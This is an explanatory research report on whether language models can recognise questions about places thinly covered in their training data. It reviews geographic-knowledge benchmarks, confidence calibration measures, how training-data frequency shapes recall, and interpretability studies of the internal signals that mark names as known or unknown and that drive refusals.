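# Can Language Models Detect When a Question Lies Outside Their Geographic Coverage?

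## What it means for a question to lie outside a model's geographic coverage

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it, and most of what the model can state about the world comes from that collection. The collection contains far more about London and Paris than about the interior of Sabah, a Malaysian state on Borneo. Geographic coverage means how much a model has learned from its training data about a place, its institutions and its customs. A place or topic is thinly covered if the training data contained little text about it. A model that cannot tell when a question concerns a thinly covered place or topic will answer it as fluently as a question about Paris.

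Among the Murut Tahol, the largest subgroup of the Murut people of Sabah, a family mourns a man for seven days and a woman for four, according to JKKN's *ADAT RESAM DAN BUDAYA KAUM MURUT SUKU TAHOL*, a page on the group's death customs from Malaysia's national department for culture and arts. A model asked how long these mourning periods last can respond in four ways. It can answer, rightly or wrongly. It can hedge by giving an answer marked as uncertain ("probably seven days for a man, but I am not sure"). It can search, if its developer has connected it to a search tool, and work from what it finds. Or it can abstain by declining to answer or responding "I don't know". Many experiments remove search and leave the model to answer from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this setting closed-book.

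Wrong answers to questions like this rarely look wrong. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models 1,064 questions about local culture, in 11 languages, and sorted the wrong responses by type. In the largest group, 47.3% of wrong responses, the model had misidentified a practice, belief or symbol, typically by giving a nearby custom or dish instead of the right one. One question asks how many times mourners strike a gong at a Murut Kolor funeral, for a man and for a woman. The Tahol also strike a gong, but according to JKKN the count depends on the manner of death, with six or eight strokes after illness or old age and a rapid continuous beat after an accident or a murder. A model that knows a little about Murut funerals could easily apply one group's custom to the other and give a specific, plausible, wrong answer.

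### A matter of degree

A model's geographic coverage is a matter of degree. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 between 118 and 125 factual questions about each of the 54 African countries. The model answered 28.8% correctly for Chad and 58.4% for Morocco, with the other 52 countries in between. Topic mattered more than country. The model scored 98% on politics and 96% on culture, but 26% on official statistics such as fertility and mortality rates. It would likely know an African country's capital but usually fail to give the same country's correct fertility rate.

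Coverage also varies within countries. On *CARTE* (2026), a standard set of test questions about the regions of France, models from three families did better on the capital region and on national matters than on the other regions.

Coverage also differs between models. On the Chinese questions that Chen and colleagues wrote, ByteDance's Doubao-2.0-Pro-H scored 55.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 44.5. On the Japanese questions, Doubao scored 27.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 48.0. The score combines the share of all questions a model answered correctly with the share it answered correctly among those it attempted. Both models attempted nearly every question, so abstention does not explain the reversal. Each set of questions is written in one language and asks about the culture around that language, so the results are only indirect evidence about coverage of places.

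All of these figures measure accuracy, or something close to it, as a proxy for coverage. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders mostly use a model's correct answers to infer what it has learned. That inference goes wrong when one set of questions is harder than another. Numerical questions about any place, for instance, seem to be hard for models. Afolabi and colleagues cite a benchmark on American counties where models scored 56.8% on narrative questions and under 15.5% on numerical ones. To control for difficulty, they asked the same 100 statistical questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, eight models averaged 20% on Nigeria and 49 to 50% on the other two. Because the questions were matched, most of that gap probably reflects how well the models know each country.

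### Four types of question

How likely a question is to fall outside a model's coverage depends on the kind of local knowledge it requires. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026), a benchmark of more than 220,000 exam questions from 86 countries, distinguishes four types.

| Type | What settles the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | Nothing local: the answer is the same everywhere | What is the square root of 144? |
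| Region-conditional | The rules or conventions of the place in question | From what age may a person vote? |
| Region-anchored | A fixed fact about one place, documented worldwide | What is the capital of Malaysia? |
| Region-embedded | A fixed fact about one place, recorded mainly in local or native-language sources | How long do the Murut Tahol mourn a man? |

Region-embedded questions are the most likely to fall outside coverage, and the four leading commercial models in the study were on average 14.5 points less accurate on them than on region-anchored ones. With region-conditional questions, the risk is that a model has learned a rule correctly but applies it to the wrong country. A driver who asks about a speed limit in Spanish could be in any of some twenty Spanish-speaking countries, and even when the question names a thinly covered country, a model may fall back on the law of a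 better-known one. A region-agnostic question cannot fall outside geographic coverage, but a model can still fail on it because of the language it is asked in.

The boundary between anchored and embedded questions is not sharp. Romanou and colleagues drew it by judging whether major English-language reference works reliably document the fact, and they had GPT-5.5 label every question. Two people who labelled a sample of 100 questions agreed with each other on 76 of them and with the model about 80% of the time. A question's type also does not always predict whether a model has learned the answer. Nigeria's fertility rate looks region-anchored because it is a national figure that an official survey publishes in English, yet models rarely know it. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that this is because the figure is in a table inside a PDF, while training text is mostly running prose.

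### Four situations that look alike

When a model gives no answer or a wrong one about Sabah, a gap in coverage is only one possible cause.

The simplest case is a fact the model never learned. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) defines this strictly. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $Q$ the set of all ways of asking for a fact, each a question $q$ paired with its right answer $a$. The fact is unknown to the model if $P_\theta(a \mid q) < \epsilon$ for every pair in $Q$, so no wording raises the probability of the right answer to the threshold $\epsilon$. If only some wordings reach the threshold, the model has learned the fact, but whether it produces the right answer depends on the prompt.

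Nobody can try every wording of a question, so a single wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models had stored a fact by showing them a Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and checking whether they could supply it. A fact counted as stored if a majority of the gradable responses were right. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, though, such models could not recall 25 to 33% of the facts when asked ordinary questions, and the failures fell disproportionately on rarer facts. A wrong answer is therefore not proof of missing data. But all the facts came from Wikipedia, so the result does not carry over to customs that Wikipedia never described.

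In a second situation, the model can recall a fact in only one language. *ECLeKTic* (2025) tests for this by taking facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in just one of 12 languages and asking closed-book questions about them in the others. Transfer is often poor. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continues a model's training after removing the Persian text about certain subjects, and finds that the model cannot recall in Persian most of what it learned about them in English. Models can also fail in English. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) describes questions that a model answers correctly in the original language but answers with a plausible error when they are translated into English. Prompting methods that take a question through other languages can recover such facts, and *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports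 that they yield gains of up to 21% on ECLeKTic's transfer measure.

One therefore needs to ask a question in at least two languages before blaming a wrong answer on coverage. For the Nigerian statistics, accuracy was low in English and 9 points lower in Yorùbá. When Afolabi and colleagues let the models reply in English to questions in four Nigerian languages, average accuracy changed by less than two points in each. Most of those facts seem to be missing, or at least unreachable, in every language the team tried.

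Some questions have no answer for anyone. If a question asks for the census results of an African country that has never run a census, more training text would not help. The survey on knowledge boundaries groups ambiguous and controversial questions with these. "How long do the Murut mourn?" is ambiguous because the Murut include more than one group and the Tahol mourning period depends on the sex of the dead person. A good reply points out the false premise or asks which group the user means, and a model could do either one, whether or not it knows much about Sabah.

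A model may also refuse to answer because a topic is sensitive. A border dispute may fill thousands of pages of training text, and a model may still decline to name the rightful owner because its developer trained it to stay out of such arguments. This looks like abstention for lack of knowledge, but it is not evidence about coverage. The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) uses "refusal rate" to mean how often a model admits to having no data, which is nearly the opposite of refusing to discuss something it knows about. The audit ranks countries by this rate and finds most of the highest rates in Sub-Saharan Africa. It also describes an evasive reply that fits neither category, in which the model talks about a country's technology industry in general but gives neither the requested figure nor a clear "I don't know".

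Studies also add to the confusion by scoring the same "I don't know" differently. Chen and colleagues group refusals, expressions of uncertainty and replies that offer only background into a separate category of non-answers. Afolabi and colleagues mark refusals as incorrect, while Calderon and colleagues exclude unattempted answers from the accuracy calculation.

### Three kinds of confidence

A model can notice that a question lies outside its coverage only if some signal behaves differently there. The obvious one is confidence, a number meant to express how likely an answer is to be right. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) measures confidence in three ways across 16 African languages and English.

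Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) it might write next. On a multiple-choice question, Grimbly takes the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to add up to one. This requires access to the probabilities, which several commercial models do not provide. Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, is a number the model writes when asked for one. Chen and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 along with each answer, and told the model to watch for cultural blind spots. Agreement confidence is the share of repeated answers to the same question that match the most common one. Grimbly draws ten answers per question. If seven of ten replies about the Murut Tahol gave the same pair of numbers, the agreement confidence would be 0.7.

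A model's stated confidence, the consistency of its answers and its hedging may not match. A model may write "95" beside an answer that it would change on the next attempt, so a report that a model "was confident" means little unless we know which kind of confidence the researcher measured. Hedging is even less precise, since "probably" has no fixed value. Grimbly cites work on five widely used languages which found that expressions of high certainty often accompanied wrong answers and that people relied heavily on those expressions.

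### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good in two quite different senses. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

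where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Zero is perfect. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9 and 40 at 0.5, and half of each group are right. The first bin contributes $0.6 \times |0.5 - 0.9| = 0.24$, the second contributes nothing, and the ECE is 0.24. The result depends on how one draws the bins. Chen and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and Grimbly uses fifteen with equal numbers of answers, so their figures are not directly comparable.

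Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

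A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Grimbly gives an example that shows how far ECE and AUROC can diverge. A model gets 30% of its answers right and reports 30% confidence on every one. Its ECE is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, so its confidence scores are useless for deciding which answers to trust. The reverse can also happen. A model that is right 30% of the time, and reports 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one, has a perfect AUROC of 1 but an ECE of about 0.68 with ten equal-width bins. The second model is easier to fix, because an outsider can rescale its confidence scores without changing their order, while no rescaling that keeps the order can improve the first model's AUROC.

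A model may detect that a place is unfamiliar without detecting which of its answers about that place are wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about France, gets 80 right and reports a confidence of 0.8 on all of them, then answers 100 about Sabah, gets 30 right and reports 0.3 on all of them. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over the 200 answers is about 0.75. Within each place, however, the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level, because its confidence never varies there. A score that pools well and thinly covered places can therefore make the ability to detect unfamiliar places look like the ability to detect wrong answers.

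In research on when models should abstain, "coverage" means the share of questions that a model answers. This report uses "answer rate" for that share and "selective risk" for the error rate among the questions the model answered. A model that answers every question about Chad has an answer rate of 100% there, even if its geographic coverage of the country is limited.

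## How scarce text about a place becomes missing knowledge

The training corpus of the OLMo-2 models is public, so researchers can count what is in it. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often it mentions each of 215 countries and territories. China appears 441 million times, France about 212 million, Brazil 67 million and Luxembourg 6.8 million. A few names are very common and the great majority are rare. Words in English follow the same pattern, known as Zipf's law.

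Mention counts do not track population. Brazil has three times the population of France but a third of the mentions. Luxembourg gets about ten mentions per resident, while China gets about one for every three residents. Mentions are a crude measure of what a model could learn, because a shipping notice that names Luxembourg adds nothing about the country's inheritance law. Still, a corpus that rarely names a place can't contain many facts about it.

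Chan and colleagues also tested how this imbalance affects a model during training. They trained small models (163 million parameters) from scratch on ordinary text mixed with made-up sentences comparing countries, and checked at intervals how the models answered questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. With the right amount of comparison data, the models went through three phases. At first they picked whichever country they had seen more often, in this example France, although Brazil is about fifteen times its size. Then they favoured whichever country came first, or last, in the question. They picked the right answer only late in training.

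To test whether word frequency caused the early bias, the team resampled the text so that every country appeared about equally often. The early phase became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. Because the researchers changed the frequencies themselves, this is evidence that frequency causes the bias, at least in small models. The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, though not every phase appeared on every task. The small models never lost the bias completely, and even late in training they were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country.

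A model that has not learned a fact still gives an answer, and it tends to draw that answer from whatever it has seen most. If the question is about a place with little training text, the answer will usually be something about a place with more.

### A formula for recall

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, studied how much text a model needs before it can recall a fact, and fitted a formula that combines the amount of text with the size of the model. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "energy" down to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". An automated service looked up each reference in public catalogues and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the record. Another model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. Multiplying the scores for accuracy and relevance gives a quality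 score between 0 and 1.

The team could not see the training data of these models. As a stand-in for how much text each topic had, they used the number of works on it in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications. The formula is

$$\text{quality} = \sigma\bigl(a \log_{10} P + b \log_{10} S + c\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of works on the topic. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

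The idea behind the formula is that a network stores many more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the facts overlap, which interpretability researchers call superposition. When the model retrieves one fact, the others interfere with it. More text about a fact strengthens its signal, and more parameters reduce the interference. Recall depends on the ratio of signal to interference, and the logarithm of a ratio splits into separate terms, which is why $P$ and $S$ appear as a sum of logarithms. Smith and colleagues say that this account motivates the formula but does not prove it. They chose the S-curve because it is convenient and stays between 0 and 1.

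They fitted the formula to 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and got $a = 1.48$, $b = 0.46$ and $c = -5.19$. The fit explains 60% of the variation in quality ($R^2 = 0.60$). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, on which OpenAlex lists 1,222,665 works:

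$$1.48 \times 1.85 + 0.46 \times 6.09 - 5.19 \approx 0.34, \qquad \sigma(0.34) \approx 0.58$$

OpenAlex lists 32 works on preventing school dropout in rural areas. With that count, the middle term falls to 0.69, the sum to −1.77 and the predicted quality to 0.15. The results of the same calculation for other sizes follow.

| Model size (parameters) | Climate change | Rural school dropout | Works needed for a quality of 0.5 |
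|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | about 240 million |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 | about 220,000 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | about 780 |

None of the 24 topics has close to 240 million works, so the formula predicts that an 8-billion-parameter model will do badly on all of them. Making a model ten times larger adds 1.48 to the sum, the same as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. Larger models therefore recall rarer things, but they still do much worse on the rarest topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need roughly 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, which is still about twenty times the size of the largest model they tested.

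Quality falls gradually as models get smaller, and the kinds of errors change. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters produced fully verifiable references 72% of the time, against 30% for the 8-billion version. Mid-sized models often name a real paper but get the year or a co-author wrong. The smallest models repeat stock details. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used an author called Smith in all 24 topics. Chan and colleagues saw the same fallback on frequent material with countries.

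The formula describes scholarly references in English, and nobody has fitted it to facts about places. I would not expect its coefficients to hold for Murut funeral customs, which have no entry count in OpenAlex. There are other reasons to trust the formula's shape more than its numbers. $S$ is only a proxy, and it mixes how often the literature repeats a fact with how many different facts there are. The study is also correlational, and models of the same size can differ widely. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, run without step-by-step reasoning, averaged 0.05. One author co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other four compared its ratings with those of human reviewers, who agreed with 94% of them.

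The direction of the effect is much more certain, since quality rose with topic frequency in 37 of the 38 models. Smith and colleagues also cite Kandpal and others (2023), who counted actual training documents and found that accuracy on a question correlated strongly with the number of documents containing the relevant entity.

### Events, counties and regions

Researchers have directly tested models' knowledge of places at several scales. An early test, *WorldBench* (2024), asked models for national indicators such as GDP and literacy rates in more than 180 countries and found that recall varied significantly by region. The models it tested are now several generations old.

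*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tests models on events rather than statistics. The team collected Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events for 22 countries, covering 2015 to April 2025. They followed the links to news articles and had a model write questions from them. Nine models answered the questions in English, without search. For 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap, for countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was 41 points. Some of the models had training data that ended in 2023, so the team repeated the analysis with earlier events only. Nine countries still trailed by at least 20 points, and the largest gap was 40.

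Some of the samples are small, with only 144 English questions about the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 59 about Papua New Guinea. But the sampling error on 144 questions is about eight points either way, which is far too small to explain a 40-point gap. The choice of events may even make the gap look smaller than it is. Wikipedia's pages list 3,843 American events for the period and only 185 Congolese ones, so the American questions probably cover more minor events.

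Accuracy on the pre-2023 events rose with a country's GDP, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation with population was only 0.15. This fits the mention counts in the OLMo-2 corpus, where Luxembourg appears often for its size. Wealth presumably matters because richer countries put more text online, though 22 countries are too few to separate this from other effects of wealth.

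Coverage can be thin even within the best-covered country. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) contains 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, based on census tables, local news and local Reddit groups. Afolabi and colleagues cite this benchmark for the gap between narrative and numerical questions, but the scores they quote come from models with web search. In closed-book tests, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 52.5% on narrative questions and 12.8% on numerical ones, while GPT-4o scored 32.8% and 6.2%.

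These low scores have several causes besides geography. The numerical questions are very hard. One is what percentage of a county's cropland was fertilised in 2022, and an answer counts as right only if it is within 2% of the true value. Some of the other questions are about recent events. The Reddit threads date from January 2024 to March 2025, but GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, so it could not have learned some of the answers. The benchmark also has no matching questions about well-known places, so it can't show how much of the shortfall comes from thin coverage.

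Alibaba's Qwen3 models scored about the same on narrative questions regardless of size: 27.5% with 14 billion parameters, 27.7% with 32 billion and 27.3% with 235 billion. If the formula from Smith and colleagues applied here, going from 14 to 32 billion parameters should have raised the score to about 39%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the architecture of current models is badly suited to local knowledge. A simpler explanation is that many of these facts were never in the training data, or appeared once in a county newsletter, and adding parameters doesn't supply missing facts.

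*CARTE* runs the same kind of test for the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica, with 3,132 multiple-choice questions on topics from farming to dialect. Accuracy differed by twelve points between the best-known region and the least-known. The 32 models in the main group were fairly small, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and the best of them, the French model Luciole-23B, answered about three quarters of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95% overall and 89% on the questions that were hardest for the small models. An earlier Gemini model wrote the questions, which may have raised its score. Even so, a regional gap measured on small models may mostly disappear in a large one, at least for a country as well documented as France.

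*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on questions whose answers are lists, such as all the nominees for an award in a given year. Models did best on content from North and South America and worst on content from Africa and Asia. About 78% of the questions are centred on the United States, so the ranking of the other regions is based on far fewer questions. GPT-5.4 had the best score without extended reasoning, 36.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines completeness with correctness. When the researchers gave a subset of models the Wikipedia page containing the answer, scores rose by 34 to 65 points. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 34.6 to 84.7. So the models could mostly understand the questions and organise the answers, but they lacked the facts or could not recall them.

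### Facts that only local sources record

The comparisons between countries mix facts that the whole world has written about with facts that only local people have. Romanou and colleagues separated the two in their exam questions, calling the first kind region-anchored and the second region-embedded. The four commercial models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. The drop was smallest for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 86.4% to 75.2%, and largest for GPT-5.4-mini, from 79.4% to 62.5%. For the open-weight models, which anyone can download, the drop averaged 14.4 points.

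Those figures are for questions in their original languages. Translating the questions into English increased the average drop for the four commercial models to about 21 points. This could mean that the models learned these facts mainly from local-language text and could not always retrieve them through English. Imperfect translation could also explain the larger drop, especially for words that name a local dish or ritual.

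The comparison is also somewhat circular, because GPT-5.5 decided which questions count as region-embedded and might partly have labelled as "embedded" the things it found unfamiliar. Human annotators mostly agreed with the labels, which makes unfamiliarity less likely to be the full explanation for them. But no one has checked the labels against document counts, so the 14.5 points do not measure how accuracy changes with the amount of text.

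Romanou and colleagues then looked for facts that no model seems to have. They call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance (25% with four options) on it both in the original language and in English. They counted only region-anchored and region-embedded questions, and 13.6% of these were dark. The share varied widely between countries.

| Country | Questions | Knowledge-dark | At chance | Below chance |
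|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 5,708 | 34.2% | 17.6% | 16.6% |
| Nigeria | 8,406 | 30.0% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Ethiopia | 2,013 | 25.3% | 9.2% | 16.1% |
| Iran | 7,175 | 16.8% | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| Kenya | 2,189 | 15.2% | 6.5% | 8.7% |
| Qatar | 259 | 37.5% | 4.6% | 32.8% |

The most natural explanation is that the models' training data held very little about Ghana and Nigeria. Testing in two languages is meant to rule out the alternative, that the training data covered the facts but the models can't process the language of the questions. I doubt that it fully does so for these countries. The Nigerian questions come in 13 languages, and even the strongest models do very poorly in some of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, scored 25% on the exams in Tangale and 30% on those in Jju, both Nigerian languages, and 23% on those in Oromo, from Ethiopia. GPT-5.5 produced all the English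 translations, without full human checking. If the leading models can barely process Tangale, a translation from it may well be garbled, and then every model will fail the question in English too.

Some of the missing knowledge about Nigeria and Ghana is therefore probably a language problem, but it is hard to say how much without professional translations of the same questions. A large gap remains in the matched statistics on Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, where the original questions were in English and language was not an issue.

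### Worse than guessing

The last two columns of the table show different kinds of failure. If none of the 23 models had learned the answer to a question and each picked one of the four options at random, about six would be right on average, and two or fewer would be right only about 5% of the time. So when nearly every model gets a question wrong, ignorance alone is a poor explanation, and something must be drawing the models towards a particular wrong answer.

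One possible explanation is that the models share a false belief. Most large models train on overlapping collections of web text, so they are likely to make the same substitutions, such as attributing a well-documented group's custom to its neighbours. The frequency bias that Chan and colleagues found would make such substitutions more likely. Smith and colleagues also cite research on "knowledge overshadowing", in which common knowledge suppresses the recall of related but rarer facts.

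The other possible explanation is that the models are right and the answer key is wrong. *CARTE* gives some idea of how common this is. After testing, reviewers researched the answers again for the 190 questions that more than 90% of the 32 small models had failed. That success rate is well below chance for five options, including "I don't know". The reviewers removed 41 questions, typically because official statistics conflicted or more than one option was defensible, and confirmed the other 149. So about a fifth of these questions were faulty, and the rest were genuine model failures.

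That proportion may not hold for the exam questions that Romanou and colleagues collected. A model wrote most of the French questions, but the collected questions come from real exams, which have their own problems: extraction errors, outdated answer keys, and answers that follow one national curriculum on a disputed point. Qatar's results look suspicious because almost all of its dark questions are below chance, whereas the two kinds are about equally common in Ghana and Nigeria. With only 259 questions, a single exam with a misaligned answer key could produce that result, but nobody seems to have checked.

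A model may be able to notice its own ignorance when it is guessing, because its agreement confidence or token-probability confidence may be low. If it holds a false belief, it may pick the same wrong option every time with high probability, and then neither measure would reveal the error. In Ghana and Nigeria, about one regional question in six could involve such a false belief, if the answer keys are sound.

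This inference applies group results to individual models, and it could be wrong. A score of 25% across 23 models does not prove that any of them was unsure, since they could each have been confident in different answers. A group can also score below chance when every model only slightly favours the same wrong option. Testing the inference would require measuring each model's confidence on these same questions.

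### Why a country's name is only a rough guide

The name of a country in a question could give a model some indication of when to be cautious. In the evidence above, accuracy on events follows national wealth fairly closely, and African and Asian content came last in *ListQA*. But there are large exceptions, so the country's name alone is not a reliable guide to coverage.

Kenya's share of knowledge-dark questions is 15.2%, close to the overall average and less than half of Ghana's. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 90% on exams in Nepali, from one of the poorer countries in Asia. It scored higher on exams in Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana (56%), than on exams in Galician, from Spain (32%). Within India, it scored 92% in Gujarati and 37% in Maithili.

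Romanou and colleagues rightly warn against reading such figures as a ranking of places. The exams differ in subject and difficulty, and the scores include mathematics and science questions unrelated to any region. The Galician result is so low for a European language close to Portuguese that I would suspect the questions before the models. The same warning applies to the alarming figures for Ghana and Nigeria. Because the exams are not comparable, they can't establish that models know little about all of Africa or that they know Nepal well.

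Topic often predicts a model's accuracy better than country does. Claude Opus 5's accuracy on questions about Africa varied more than twice as much by subject as by country, and was lowest on official statistics and highest on politics. The county questions show a similar split in the United States. Accuracy seems to depend on how much readable prose exists about the particular fact, which is hard to judge from the country alone. Where a corpus is public, counting mentions of the specific person, institution or custom would be a more precise test than counting mentions of the country.

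A model that based its confidence only on the country in a question would hedge on political facts about African countries that it nearly always gets right. It would also confidently report the share of fertilised cropland in a rural US county, and its answer would almost certainly be wrong.

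## What a model registers when it meets an unfamiliar place

A model's internal activity is a better guide to whether it knows the answer to a question than the name of the country involved. Names that appeared often in the training data produce different activity from names that rarely appeared, and experiments on several models show that this difference can determine whether the model answers or declines.

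### How a network marks a name as known

A language model represents each token of its input as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each of the model's layers adds to that vector. The vector for the last token of "San Francisco" initially represents little more than a word fragment. After several layers, it also carries information about the city, if the model learned any.

A single number in such a vector rarely means anything that a person could name. To get around this, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

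$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is a fixed direction, $a_j$ is how strongly that direction is present, and $b$ is a constant. For any one token, nearly all the $a_j$ are zero. The few active directions often correspond to something recognisable, such as the sentiment of a sentence.

The team looked for directions that respond to whether the model knows a name. They took basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) for attributes of each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The team discarded everything in between. For each direction they then computed a separation score,

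$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where each $f_j$ is the share of names in that group on which the direction is active. A direction that is active on 90% of the unknown names and 5% of the known ones would score 0.85. Swapping the two terms gives the score for detecting known names.

The models have some directions that are active for known names and others that are active for unknown names. The ones that work best are in the middle layers, and the same direction works for all four types of name. In the smaller model, one direction responds to "Yellow Submarine" and another to "Turquoise Submarine", a song the Beatles never wrote. The team also tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name directions were active more often on these titles, and the known-name directions less often.

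This result is relevant to places because cities were one of the four types. One published example contrasts "San Francisco" with "Anthon", which activates the unknown-name direction and is also the name of a small town in Iowa. The cities came from Wikidata, so the unknown ones were real places about which the model could get nothing right, a situation close to thin coverage. But the study compared cities the model could and could not describe, not countries or regions, so it can't show whether the signal is equally reliable for towns in Iowa and towns in Chad.

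### How recognition turns into an answer

A direction that merely accompanies unknown names might have no effect on what the model writes. To find out, Ferrando and colleagues changed it by hand, a technique known as steering. They added a multiple of the direction to the vector while the model was running,

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

and watched the replies of the chat version of each model to 100 questions about unknown names.

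Adding the unknown-name direction made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every question in all four categories, including cities. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction lowered the refusal rate slightly. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when the known-name direction was added. Editing the weights so that no part of the network could write the unknown-name direction sharply reduced refusals.

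These interventions were large, with an added vector about twice as long as the original. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. So the direction clearly can control refusal, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of a model's ordinary refusal it accounts for.

The team also traced part of the mechanism to attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. Certain heads copy an attribute from the last token of a name to the position where the answer will begin, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to famous names, so the signal seems to impair the recall of facts as well as prompt a refusal.

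Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a related arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a group of features (the paper's term for meaningful directions) that promote replies like "I can't answer that". These features are active by default whenever a user asks a question, but other features that respond to familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball because his name suppresses the refusal. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model replies that it does not know, because nothing suppresses the refusal. The researchers got the model to answer that Batkin plays chess by artificially activating the features for known names.

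On this account, a model declines by default and recognising a name cancels that default, so the model does not have to detect that a name is unfamiliar. But a model can recognise a place's name without knowing the requested fact about it, so it may still answer wrongly about thinly covered places. The paper's examples of this circuit are people, and it includes no test on towns or regions.

Ferrando and colleagues extracted their directions from the base model, which had only learned to predict text, yet the directions also controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training had apparently linked refusal to a distinction the base model already made. Developers can therefore try to strengthen that link without having to create the signal.

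### The signal in other languages

People who ask about Cambodian villages often ask in Khmer, so a warning signal that works only in English would be of little use to them.

*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's internal vector. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains the information in an easily readable form. The main dataset pairs questions with a true premise ("When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?") with versions that have a false one ("When did Google release ChatGPT?"), in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao. The probe used the vector at the question's last token to predict whether the premise was true.

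The probes transferred best between languages in the middle layers of Llama models and in slightly later layers of Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer was the 19th and the worst was the 3rd. Early layers seem to process each language separately, while later ones seem to bring the languages into a shared representation. Even in the best layer, accuracy fell from 89% to 79% when the team applied a probe trained on English questions to Khmer ones. Probes trained on Khmer lost relatively little accuracy when applied to other languages.

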